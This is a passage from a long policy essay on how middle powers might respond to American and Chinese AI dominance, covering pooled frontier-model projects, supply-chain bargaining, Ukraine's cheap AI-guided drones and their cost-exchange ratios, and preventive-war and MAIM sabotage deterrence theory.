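Leicht expects the price to rise faster than governments can agree to pay it. In a June interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that six months' delay would add at least $100 billion, because chips would be scarcer and American laboratories further ahead. At that rate, the price had reached about $600 billion by December. The EU announced its plan for very large AI data centres in February 2025 and opened the tender 17 months later, in July 2026. A similar wait would add about $280 billion at Leicht's rate.

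The United States could also obstruct the project. Nearly all the chips would come from Nvidia, and the best coding agents are American. Washington could refuse to export either, or retaliate by imposing tariffs or withholding intelligence. It could also offer one member a better deal. Suppose the project needs all six partners and each has a 90% chance of staying for four years. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six stay is only 53%. Leicht would make members pay at the start, without refunds. If that raised each partner's chance of staying to 98%, the chance that all six stay would rise to 89%, but some governments would then refuse to join.

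Treasuries would have to borrow to fund a product with no proven market. Leicht compares this to spending on a warplane, which no one expects to make a profit. He proposes that governments own the company, as they once did with Airbus, but still thinks finance ministers would say no.

Europe has completed one such project despite American objections. In 2001 the Pentagon urged European defence ministers to reconsider Galileo, a satellite navigation system that would end their dependence on GPS. Galileo now works well, but it did not begin offering services until December 2016. It was still worth having after 15 years because satellite navigation had changed slowly. A frontier model can fall behind within months, so the coalition would have to keep paying after it caught up.

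Leicht prefers compute-for-access deals, but he would back the project if governments truly wanted it and Washington blocked those deals.

### What joint defence programmes have delivered

Existing joint programmes are a fairer test of how well allies work together. The second pillar of AUKUS, a 2021 pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, covers shared technology, including AI. In April 2023 the three countries tested drones and ground vehicles together in England, retraining target-recognition models during flight and exchanging the updated models. They later agreed to share software that analyses sonar data on their patrol aircraft, which should help all three find submarines. In September 2024 the United States waived many of the export licences its partners had needed, but kept a list of exceptions.

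Pillar II of AUKUS has so far produced more trials and legal changes than new equipment. Because it includes the United States, the leader in military AI, it gives Britain and Australia better access to American technology rather than independence from it.

The European Defence Fund supports research by companies from several EU countries. Its budget of about €8 billion for 2021–27 is just over €1.1 billion a year, or 0.3% of what EU governments spent on defence in 2024. SAFE, a €150 billion scheme of cheap loans agreed in May 2025, is much larger. When SAFE loans pay for complex equipment, including AI, the supplier must be able to change the design without permission from a country outside the scheme, which addresses the problem India has with its Rafales. The loans are too recent to have delivered much, and a large share of the money is for conventional equipment such as air defences and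 ammunition.

Canada joined SAFE, but talks with Britain broke down in November 2025 over an entry fee of a few billion euros. Governments that could not agree on that sum would find it hard to divide up $500 billion.

Agreeing on who controls a joint programme can be as difficult as funding it. France and Germany launched a joint fighter programme in 2017, and Spain joined later. By the end of 2025 it had not flown a demonstrator, largely because the French company Dassault and Airbus, which represents Germany, disagreed about who should lead. Britain, Italy and Japan started a rival programme in 2022, which has moved faster so far, and gave their three manufacturers equal shares in the joint company. Both programmes have three member states, so the difference in speed probably has more to do with how they share control than with their size.

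*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a 2026 Chatham House paper, recommends joint funds and common purchasing rules for states that trust each other and face the same threats. It calls this option "share" and argues that its main value is defensive, because a group is harder to bully than a single state. According to the paper, small groups such as the Nordic countries are likely to coordinate more easily than the whole EU.

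Brookings proposes a more limited kind of pooling that it calls modular sovereignty. Partners would share work that needs scale, such as large training runs and testing, while each kept control of its own applications. They would use an American or Chinese open-weight model wherever they could adapt it safely and cheaply. Factories could also improve a shared model by training it on their own premises and sending back only the changes to its parameters. Allied armed forces might do the same with radar recordings they would never hand over.

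Brookings' best example is Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is building models for robots and industry. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it too depends on American approval. Brookings thinks a serious joint effort in industrial AI would take several hundred billion dollars, which may be no cheaper than Leicht's project. But the partners could build it in stages, and each stage would be useful even if the next one failed. If a frontier project ran out of money halfway, its members would be left with an outdated model and a large stock of chips.

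### Trading a bottleneck for access

A state that controls a bottleneck in the supply chain has something to trade. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, South Korea has high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and precision tools that chip plants use. Chatham House calls the strategy of becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain "specialise". It advises states to concentrate on one or two such areas, block foreign takeovers of the companies involved, and offer those companies' products in return for long-term access to AI models. As a cautionary example of a foreign takeover, it cites Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind for more than $500 million.

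A state can use a bottleneck for friendly exchange. In October 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix signed preliminary agreements to supply memory for OpenAI's data-centre programme, and OpenAI agreed to explore building data centres in South Korea. A promise to supply is easier to believe than a threat to withhold supply, because the supplier profits from keeping the promise.

Threats to withhold a product are much less dependable. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, argues that ASML has given Europe almost no leverage and has instead attracted more American pressure, because the United States can retaliate in trade, finance and security.

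Suppose an embargo costs the leader $10 billion a month and costs the smaller state that imposes it $2 billion in lost sales. If the leader responds with tariffs that cost the smaller state another $10 billion a month, the smaller state loses $12 billion a month in total. If its economy produces $1 trillion a year, that is 1.2% of annual output every month, while the leader's $10 billion is about 0.03% of a $30 trillion economy. These figures are invented, but the difference in size is roughly that between the Netherlands and the United States.

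Bottlenecks also differ in how quickly a cutoff does damage. A chipmaker that receives no new lithography machines can keep using its old ones, so the cutoff mainly limits its expansion. ASML could disrupt production sooner by withholding spare parts and engineers. But many of its most advanced machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so an embargo meant to hurt American AI companies would hurt those two countries first. It would also reduce the supply of chips that Europe wants to buy. American law also covers some foreign equipment that uses American technology.

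Cutting off memory supplies would take effect faster, because every new AI processor needs memory. Processor production would fall as soon as stocks ran out, and the American company Micron could replace only part of the supply. But South Korea relies on American protection against North Korea, so it is among the states least able to threaten a cutoff.

Past embargoes have had mixed results. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The plants kept running, South Korea invested in other sources, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. China had more success in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths and magnets. Some car factories stopped production, and in the truce that followed the United States lifted its new limits on selling chip-design software to China. China had a near-monopoly and an economy large enough to withstand retaliation,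 an advantage no middle power has alone.

Pooling several bottlenecks might make up for some of that. guywj suggests forming a coalition to bargain for access first, and attempting Leicht's project only if that fails. The coalition could break up in either case, but its members would lose far less from a failed negotiation than from a failed laboratory. Leicht would use the same bottlenecks more narrowly, as a "coercion shield" to make Washington keep allowing chip sales to the project. That threat is more credible than most because the coalition would only be asking the United States to keep allowing sales that Nvidia profits from and would lobby for.

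*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* goes further and argues that middle powers should be willing to side with China if Washington refuses them access. India or Japan could hardly make that threat believable, because they fear China more than losing access to a model. Brookings opposes using bottlenecks as pressure at all, because it would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It also points to a draft State Department letter to governments, reported by Reuters in August, which says membership of Pax Silica rules out "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting aims. If Washington sends that letter, even a peaceful coalition may look hostile.

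### Building a model or adapting one

The main argument against these efforts to build AI is that middle powers gain more from using it well than from making it. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that the race still open to middle powers is to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. Ball has worked on AI policy at the White House, and the advice would suit American exporters, but it could still be right. If a force needs three years to integrate a model, making the model at home doesn't shorten that time.

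National models can even do harm. Leicht warns in *Import imperatives* that a government that has paid for a national model may force its officials and companies to use it, even when foreign models are better. It may also delay other plans for years because it believes the project is about to succeed. He therefore supports modest aid for companies like Mistral, provided it does not hinder imports.

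*The Moonshot* argues against staying a few months behind the frontier on purpose. If the United States withholds its best models, followers can no longer study or distil them, and being second gives little protection. If it doesn't, a state can import the best model and doesn't need a worse one. But this argument leaves out a temporary loss of access, as happened in June. A state with a slightly older model on its own servers could have kept working for those 18 days. Leicht accepts this in *Import imperatives*, where he suggests that Mistral could serve as a shared fallback for European allies.

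South Korea's experience supports both adapting existing models and building them at home. Its defence ministry chose to adapt civilian models, but the companies doing that work include Naver Cloud and NC AI, which learned how by building their own. NC AI says its robotics model nearly matches Nvidia's on 18 tasks with about a quarter of the processors. Engineers who have built models can also look for hidden faults in a downloaded Chinese model, which a ministry that only buys software would struggle to do.

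A shared fallback model need not cost much. At Leicht's upper price of $100,000 per chip, including the data centre, the 4,000 chips behind Large 4 would cost about $400 million. Even if research and failed attempts took five times as many, the hardware would cost $2 billion, or 0.4% of the cost of the frontier project. Such a model could keep planning and logistics software running during a cut-off. It would be much less useful against an enemy using a better model to search the same networks for flaws.

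## Cheap drones and fast adaptation

A state that can neither buy the leader's systems nor build its own can still try to produce the same effects. If drones costing about $1,000 each can wreck armoured vehicles, an army can stop a column of them without tanks or jets. The strategy is to field large numbers of cheap, partly autonomous weapons, see how they fail in combat, and change them within weeks. Ukraine has taken this strategy furthest, against an enemy with more soldiers, more money and a larger arms industry.

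Most of these drones still have a human pilot. AI usually takes over part of the flight, often the last stretch, where jamming tends to cut the radio link. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target and the software keeps the drone heading for it after the link fails.

### Working out a cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack, divided by what the attacker spends on it. A ratio below one favours the defender.

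Russia's most common long-range drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds as the Geran. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, has put the price of the ordinary propeller-driven version at about $35,000. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that stopping one of the newer jet-powered versions costs Ukraine between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on what it fires. Only small interceptor drones are near the bottom of that range. If every shot hit, stopping a $35,000 drone would cost about 0.06 times the drone's price with the cheapest interceptor and about 114 times with the most expensive missile.

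But interceptors often miss. Suppose each small interceptor has an even chance of hitting and the defender sends four at every drone. The chance that all four miss is 0.5^4, or about 6%, so the defence stops about 94% of drones. That is consistent with the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026), which says Ukraine's air force reports stopping 90 to 95% of propeller drones. The defender spends $8,000 per drone, which raises the ratio to 0.23.

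The air force intercepted only about 60% of jet drones. In this example, that would mean each interceptor's chance of hitting had fallen from 50% to about 20%, and the defender would need about 12 interceptors per drone to intercept 94% again.

The ratio also excludes the damage from drones that get through. The table assumes an attack by 100 drones, each of which does $1 million of damage if it gets through.

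| Attackers | Sent at each drone | Cost of interceptors | Drones that get through | Defender's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drones | 4 small interceptors | $0.8 million | 6 | about $7 million |
| Jet drones | 4 small interceptors | $0.8 million | 40 | about $41 million |
| Jet drones | 12 small interceptors | $2.4 million | 6 | about $9 million |
| Either | 1 missile with a 90% chance of hitting | $400 million | 10 | about $410 million |

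The 100 propeller drones cost Russia $3.5 million. Ukraine spends much less than that on interceptors, but its total cost, including the damage, is about twice what Russia spent.

Against jet drones, another $1.6 million of interceptors prevents about $34 million of damage, so at these prices the defender should buy as many as it can. The difficulty is making enough of them. Russia launched more than 2,800 jet drones in August 2026, and using 12 interceptors against each would take about 34,000 in a month. Each interceptor would probably also cost more than $2,000, because the jet drones fly at up to 650 km/h. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, thinks engineers can design interceptors that fast but that producing them cheaply in large numbers is much harder, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's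 next major hurdle* (2026).

Firing an expensive missile at a cheap drone can make sense. A $4 million missile with a 90% chance of hitting is worth firing at a drone that would otherwise do more than about $4.4 million of damage, unless the defender will need the missile later against a ballistic missile that nothing else can stop.

The attacker's cost per hit also depends on how many drones miss, and estimates of that differ widely. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counted 886 hits from 5,131 launches in one month, or 17%. At $35,000 per drone, each hit cost Russia about $200,000. Unnamed sources in RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026) put the hit rate at only 3 to 5%, which would make each hit cost $700,000 to $1.2 million. If a hit does $1 million of damage, Russia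 destroys about five times what it spends at a 17% hit rate, but roughly breaks even at 3 to 5%.

### Ruzic's argument from the Lancet

Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst, argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that shortages can push armed forces to adapt faster than richer ones. Ruzic compares three ways of buying military AI. Western procurement prioritises reliability, legal review and certification, and usually takes five to ten years to turn a concept into a deployed weapon. Russia fields imperfect weapons early and fixes them within weeks. Chinese procurement is opaque, but Ruzic infers from outside signs that China combines advanced commercial technology with fast fielding.

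The main evidence comes from the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000 and is often used against targets that cost several million dollars each. Ruzic cites about 2,800 recorded strikes and a Russian claim that 77.7% hit their targets.

Ruzic takes these figures from Army Recognition's *Exclusive Report*, which gives a fuller breakdown. Of 2,806 recorded Lancet launches, 738 destroyed their targets, 1,444 damaged them, 417 had an unknown result, and the remaining 207 were known misses. A "hit" therefore includes any damage, and only 26% of the recorded launches destroyed their targets.

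The count of Lancet strikes comes from LostArmour, a Russian website that tracks equipment losses through published footage, according to www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025). It can miss failed strikes because nobody has to publish them. Brooks, who analyses combat footage, notes that many Lancet videos stop before the damage is visible, which usually means the strike failed. 19FortyFive's *Watch This* adds that Russian propagandists have re-edited old clips to inflate the number of successes. Yuriy Sak, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, told Reuters that Ukraine was shooting down one or two Lancets every day, according to the blog Isegoria. If 2,000 failures went unrecorded, the real hit rate would be 45%.

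However, the argument about cost holds even if the hit rate was much lower. At $32,500 each, the recorded Lancets cost about $124,000 per target destroyed. If another 2,000 had failed, the figure would be about $212,000, still far less than the price of a modern self-propelled howitzer. These sums exclude the reconnaissance drones that find the targets, and some of the targets were old guns worth much less. But the Lancet was clearly dangerous. An independent researcher cited in the Conflict Intelligence Team's *Restrictions on the use of Western weaponry on Russian soil* (2024) counted 29 pieces of Ukrainian equipment damaged or destroyed on the Kharkiv front in May 2024, at least 16 of them by Lancets.

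It is much less clear that we can learn anything about AI from the Lancet's record. In early 2024, Breaking Defense reported on an analysis suggesting that Russia had switched off the drone's AI guidance. If so, human pilots scored many of the Lancet's hits.

Russia is also a poor example of what a small state can do, because it spent about $149 billion on its armed forces in 2024, more than any middle power. It got round some of the limits on its technology. A Lancet drone that Ukraine displayed in 2023 contained chips from the American companies Nvidia and Xilinx, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Russia’s homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023). Russia was fighting a major war while most Western ministries were buying in peacetime, so urgency may explain its speed better than scarcity does. Ruzic accepts that some shortages simply make a force weaker.

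Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost per effect. In Ruzic's example, a $30 million Reaper drone destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 each, while a $30,000 munition destroys one. The munition is ten times as cost-effective, but only if it never misses. If it destroys targets at the Lancet's recorded rate of 26%, each one costs about $114,000, and the advantage falls to less than three to one. The Reaper can also watch an area for hours and return to base. Cost per effect is still a useful measure if it includes the cost of failures and supporting equipment.

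### How Ukraine adapts

Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system with no peacetime equivalent. Charities and fundraising platforms such as Come Back Alive and United24 collect money for a particular need and meet it within days. Brave1, a government programme, takes drones, software and jamming equipment from companies and gets them into combat within weeks. Engineers work close to the units that use their products and send out updates during the fighting. Companies also take part in air defence. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Nova Poshta, Ukraine's largest private delivery company, now shoots down Shahed drones.

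Units also earn points from the government for every strike they can verify, and spend them on drones, ground robots and jammers in an online shop, the Brave1 Market, according to *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry uses the strike records to find out which products and units do best. Frontline soldiers can therefore influence what the state buys without waiting for an official requirement.

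The ministry's *Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results* lists 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025. The count for 2026 had passed 800,000 by mid-June. These figures are official and don't include misses, and the points may draw units towards targets that are easy to film. But they allow a rough estimate of the cost per hit. Kryzhanivska reported in November that Ukraine had allocated about €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026, or around €3,300 each. If hits continued at the same pace all year, Ukraine would buy about five drones and spend about €17,000 for each target hit. Some of those drones only do reconnaissance, so the cost per hit would be lower if only strike drones were counted.

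Fast approval makes this rapid adaptation possible. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. It now takes as little as two weeks, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study by a former US Army aviation officer. Asked about the risk of equipment failing at the front, a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That approach suits a $1,000 drone much better than an air defence radar.

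In July 2025 Ukraine launched a scheme called "Test in Ukraine", which lets foreign manufacturers test their products at the front against real jamming and an enemy that changes its methods. In return, Ukraine gets early access to the products.

The best available figure for AI terminal guidance and related navigation aids comes from a March 2025 CSIS report that Steckler cites, in which AI assistance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300. If the drone itself costs $1,000 and the middle of each range is right, adding the module cuts the cost per drone that reaches its target from about $6,700 to $1,700. A crew would need between one and two flights to reach a target instead of nearly seven, which matters even more to an army short of trained pilots.

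Such round ranges look like estimates rather than the results of a controlled trial. A drone that reaches its target also may not destroy it, and Steckler notes that the strikes are still imprecise. But Ukraine's armed forces have adopted the technology widely. They used more than 10,000 Hornets, American-made loitering munitions, in three months of 2026, and a defence source told Janes (2026) that AI guided most of the strikes.

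### A technical leader that is slow to field

Replicator, an American programme launched in 2023, was meant to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly against Russian jamming in Ukraine. The United States had better AI companies than Russia or Ukraine, but this technical lead was not enough to deliver the planned systems on time.

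Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups and considers what would happen to each in a major war.

| Barrier | American example | Likely effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Small drones cannot carry the computers that the best models need | More money and talent, but no guaranteed solution |
| Culture | The Army paired Shadow drones with Apache helicopters until 2025, though some units left the drones at home | Resistance fades after early setbacks |
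| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared responsibility for buying one drone | Falls quickly |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force retiring an old drone | Probably falls first |
| Industry | Drone makers need Chinese batteries and rare earths | Lasts for years |
| Testing | The Fire Scout drone helicopter flew in 2013 but did not get clearance for operations until 2019 | Becomes faster, with some minimum standard |
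| Integration | Replicator delivered drones without instructions on how to fight with them | Remains difficult |
| Oversight | In Afghanistan, some crews waited up to an hour for permission to strike | Eases, but commanders keep control |

War tends to remove barriers that are a matter of permission, but it does much less to overcome a lack of factories, components or practice. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, but the first arrived 15 months later, and Ukraine took several more months to fly them consistently. Even Ukraine's leaders at first resisted small piloted drones, and later drones with fibre-optic cables, because they seemed too primitive. They gave way after Russia had gained an early advantage. A state that waits for war to change its habits may lose territory before it adapts.

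Steckler's account fits Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, in which organisation matters as much as money. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company, won the first phase of the Pentagon's competition for cheap drones with a British partner, scoring 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points above the runner-up. American firms have to avoid Chinese parts, which one manufacturer said made drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build.

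The United States can move faster when it wants to. In summer 2025, a small company called SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that its engineers had copied from the Shahed. American forces used LUCAS in combat less than a year later.

### Whether deployment matters more than the best model

Like Leicht and Ball, RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* advises middle powers to compete at using AI well. It argues that using AI at scale often matters at least as much as having a slightly more powerful model, except in some military tasks where milliseconds count. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source AI Critical for Middle Powers' Global Standing* reaches a similar conclusion.

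The best vision models that fit on a small drone perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions, according to Steckler. Even so, modest onboard AI seems to have made drones far more likely to reach their targets. A better frontier model in a data centre would do little for a drone that has lost its radio link.

Work at headquarters is a harder test of the deployment argument. An American intelligence official quoted by Steckler said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a frontier model, to Maven raised it to 5,000. The official was comparing Claude with having no such model, and a model from six months earlier might have achieved most of the same increase. Cyber attack remains the clearest exception to the argument, because a few months' lead matters so much there.

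### Countermeasures, copies and imported parts

Cheap systems lose their value quickly once an enemy adapts. Russia responded to Ukraine's interceptors by sending faster drones. It launched five times as many jet drones in July 2026 as in June, and by late August Ukraine was stopping only about 60% of them. On 30 August the defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, said that field tests had produced four possible interceptors, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Khmara* (2026). A month later Ukraine stopped 84% of the jet drones in one attack, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026), and it stopped 82% on 7 October. Those were record days rather than averages, and the rate had been 55% shortly before, but the improvement took only weeks.

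Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) points out that Russia's faster jet drones lack the older drones' main advantage, their low price. Ukraine has to buy better interceptors in response, so both sides spend more. The contest began with cheap weapons but may end up favouring whichever side can afford more expensive ones.

Larger states can also copy a good idea and produce more of it. Russian forces carried out about 56,700 air attacks on civilian targets in 2025, mostly with long-range drones, compared with 13,300 in 2024 (Kyiv Dialogue, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI*). A Ukrainian military spokesperson conceded that the Russians "know how to scale" (Mukhina, 2026, *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale*). Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to documents that President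 Volodymyr Zelenskyy described (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

Russia uses AI guidance too. On 2 December it struck Kyiv with drones that steer themselves, and Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. A smaller state that relies on adapting faster has to keep doing so, because each advantage may last only a few months.

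Ukraine's independence is limited too. It still needs Chinese drone components after years of trying to replace them. The jet interceptors also rely on Starshield, a military satellite service that Ukraine cannot replace in the weeks it takes to redesign a drone. Musk restricted the service in October, and new speed limits in November disrupted the crews hunting Russian drones. According to one report, after three days every mission using the service had failed.

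### Denying victory and winning

Drones have done a great deal to stop Russia winning. They can make roads too dangerous to use, but infantry are still needed to occupy territory. In March 2026 the Institute for the Study of War judged that Ukrainian strikes on artillery, supplies and drone operators had probably disrupted preparations for a Russian offensive, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Russian troops were still advancing in the Donetsk region that same week, according to OSW's *Ukraine launches massed drone attacks on Russia. Day 1483 of the war* (2026).

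Ukraine does not have enough infantry. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line increasingly held by machines. Even so, Ukraine has come close to parity on much of the front, with terrible losses. To retake land, soldiers must leave cover and expose themselves to Russian drones, so the same technology that helps Ukraine defend also makes it harder to counterattack. Drones are therefore more useful to a middle power that wants to keep its territory than to one that needs to recover lost land.

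### What a state at peace can adopt

A country at peace cannot reproduce Ukraine's urgency or learn daily, as Ukraine does, from an enemy trying to defeat its equipment. Ruzic thinks it can still borrow some of Ukraine's methods, such as placing engineers with units and tying contracts to performance.

Approval rules are probably the easiest to change. A ministry can let units test cheap drones themselves and keep long trials for expensive or highly autonomous systems. Steckler warns against cutting the long trials too, because soldiers won't use equipment they don't trust. In 2025 the Pentagon reduced the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%. Steckler recommends more drone ranges, specialists who attack new systems as an enemy would, and anonymous ways for soldiers to report equipment that doesn't work.

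A state can also buy drones in small batches. Suppose a drone design stays useful for six months and a ministry wants 36,000 drones over three years. Buying them all at once would leave it with outdated stock for two and a half of those years. If it instead bought 1,000 a month and kept updating the design, it could maintain a stock of about 6,000 current drones and keep the factory running. That stock would last less than a day in a war like Ukraine's, which uses about 9,000 drones a day, so the state would also need spare parts and a plan to expand production.

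Preparing drone pilots also takes time. Ukrainian soldiers say new pilots need about three months to become even minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 in 2025. The US Marine Corps' drone courses last two to 15 days.

A state should copy weapons more cautiously than methods. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that geography, missions and enemies differ, and that the US Marine Corps chose more capable loitering munitions over a much larger number of simple drones at about $1,200 each. A small drone designed for the plains of Donetsk would struggle in the thin, cold air of the Himalayas, where India would have to fight China. Much more of Ukraine's experience applies to South Korea, which has a short, heavily defended border, a strong electronics industry and too few soldiers.

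## Stopping a rival from pulling further ahead

A middle power that buys, builds or adapts AI is trying to keep up with a leader that is still advancing. It could also try to hold the leader back by threatening to wreck its most advanced AI projects or by agreeing to limits that bind them both. Both approaches have to deal with the old danger that a state may go to war over power its rival does not have yet.

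### Why a state might fight before the balance shifts

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is almost always some settlement that would leave both states in a dispute better off than fighting. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* examines why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that they hide or exaggerate their strength. Another is that a state whose power is growing cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once it is stronger.

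Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and one of them is in decline, with a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance later. Its losses from fighting would equal 10% of the prize. Fighting now is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 on average. If the rival will later concede only what the declining state could win by fighting, waiting is worth 20 − 10 = 10. The declining state therefore has a strong motive to attack now, even if it never expects the rival to invade. In Fearon's account, such a state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

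The declining state would have no motive to fight now if the rival could credibly promise to keep to a peaceful split. If war also costs the rival 10, the rival expects only 40 from fighting now, so both would prefer a permanent split of 45 for the declining state and 55 for the rival. But once the rival's chance of winning has risen to 80%, the rival can cut its offer to 10, and the declining state will have to take it. The declining state expects this, so it does not believe the promise.

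*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that bargaining fails in this way when power shifts by more than the two sides save by avoiding war. In the example, they save 20 and the shift is 30. Even if the declining state later kept the whole saving, it would get only 30, which is less than the 40 it can expect from fighting now. If its chance of winning fell only to 35%, it could get up to 45 later, and peace would be possible.

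A slower shift also helps, because the rival can make concessions along the way. Suppose the prize pays out every year, like oil revenue, and this year's payout makes up 5% of the prize's value to the declining state. The rival hands over all of this year's payout.

| Fall in the chance of winning by next year | Value of waiting | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5 | 40 |
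| 4 points | 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 36 = 39.2 | 40 |
| 3 points | 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 37 = 40.2 | 40 |

At three points a year, the same 30-point fall takes ten years and need not cause a war. But the rival would have to give up nearly everything in the early years, so in practice the shift would probably have to be even slower.

The rising state can also limit its new strength or share it. Fearon gives the example of nineteenth-century European powers, which sometimes let others gain territory to match their own gains. A leader in AI could similarly share chips or models, and these access deals could make it safer as well as bring it customers.

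Fearon's main historical case is Germany in 1914, which feared Russia's growing army. Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks Germany's fear made its leaders more willing to risk a war but did not cause one by itself.

The model may also help explain why a preventive war against a nuclear power is unlikely. If war did 60 units of damage to the declining state instead of 10, fighting now would be worth −10, and the state would do better to wait even if it later lost the whole prize. Sabotage looks much less harmful than war to the state that starts it, so it may tempt a government that would never invade.

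Secrecy makes the problem worse. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that a fully visible military build-up should not lead to war, because the rival can deter the build-up in advance. War becomes possible when a state cannot tell what its rival is building. A government that believed superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage might attack because it suspected a rival was building it, even if the government was wrong about the advantage.

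*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on when this danger is greatest. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, and thinks a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage expects speed to cause disaster, because developers under pressure neglect safety and security. Even if Fearon is right that AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, a government may act on what it fears rather than on what is technically possible, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection.

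### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, tries to turn the motive for attack into a source of stability. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one superpower came close to completing an AI project that threatened its rival's survival, the rival would sabotage the project. Each side knows this, so neither makes the attempt. In the example above, if such a threat kept the declining state's chance of winning at 50%, that state would keep a bargaining position worth at least 40 without going to war.

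In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They think states will be tempted to sabotage rivals anyway, and that governments should make this predictable. They propose that the two sides communicate, watch each other's projects, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

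The first difficulty is knowing when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the things spies can count, such as chips and data centres, are poor guides to progress. Chinese models, for instance, have stayed within months of the American frontier with far less computing power. False alarms are also likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 2% chance of running a dangerous project in any year. If spies would detect it 90% of the time but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one, about 73% of alarms would be false. Any detector has this problem when its target is rare.

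Sabotage could also escalate. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, describes an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyber attacks to physical strikes and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder attacks gives the other side a chance to back down, but the attacker may not know whether they work until it tries them. If covert sabotage and a cyber attack each had an independent 40% chance of stopping the project, both would fail 36% of the time, and the attacker would have to choose between giving up and bombing a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that confrontations over superintelligence could be more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be much less clear.

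Dispersed computing weakens the threat further. Suppose a project runs on ten equal sites, can shift work between them without loss, and needs six more months. Destroying one site would delay it by about three weeks, and destroying five would delay it by six months. The developer would presumably keep copies of the model elsewhere, so its earlier work would survive. Physical equipment is also hard to eliminate. The Stuxnet computer worm, which press reports attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

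It is also unclear whom the threat has to persuade. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* observes that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI. A company might continue a project that the US government would rather stop, although IAPS expects the government to take more control if China began sabotaging American laboratories.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. This would be safer if both sides complied, but each would need a reason to believe the other's assurances, which is the problem Fearon describes.

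### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

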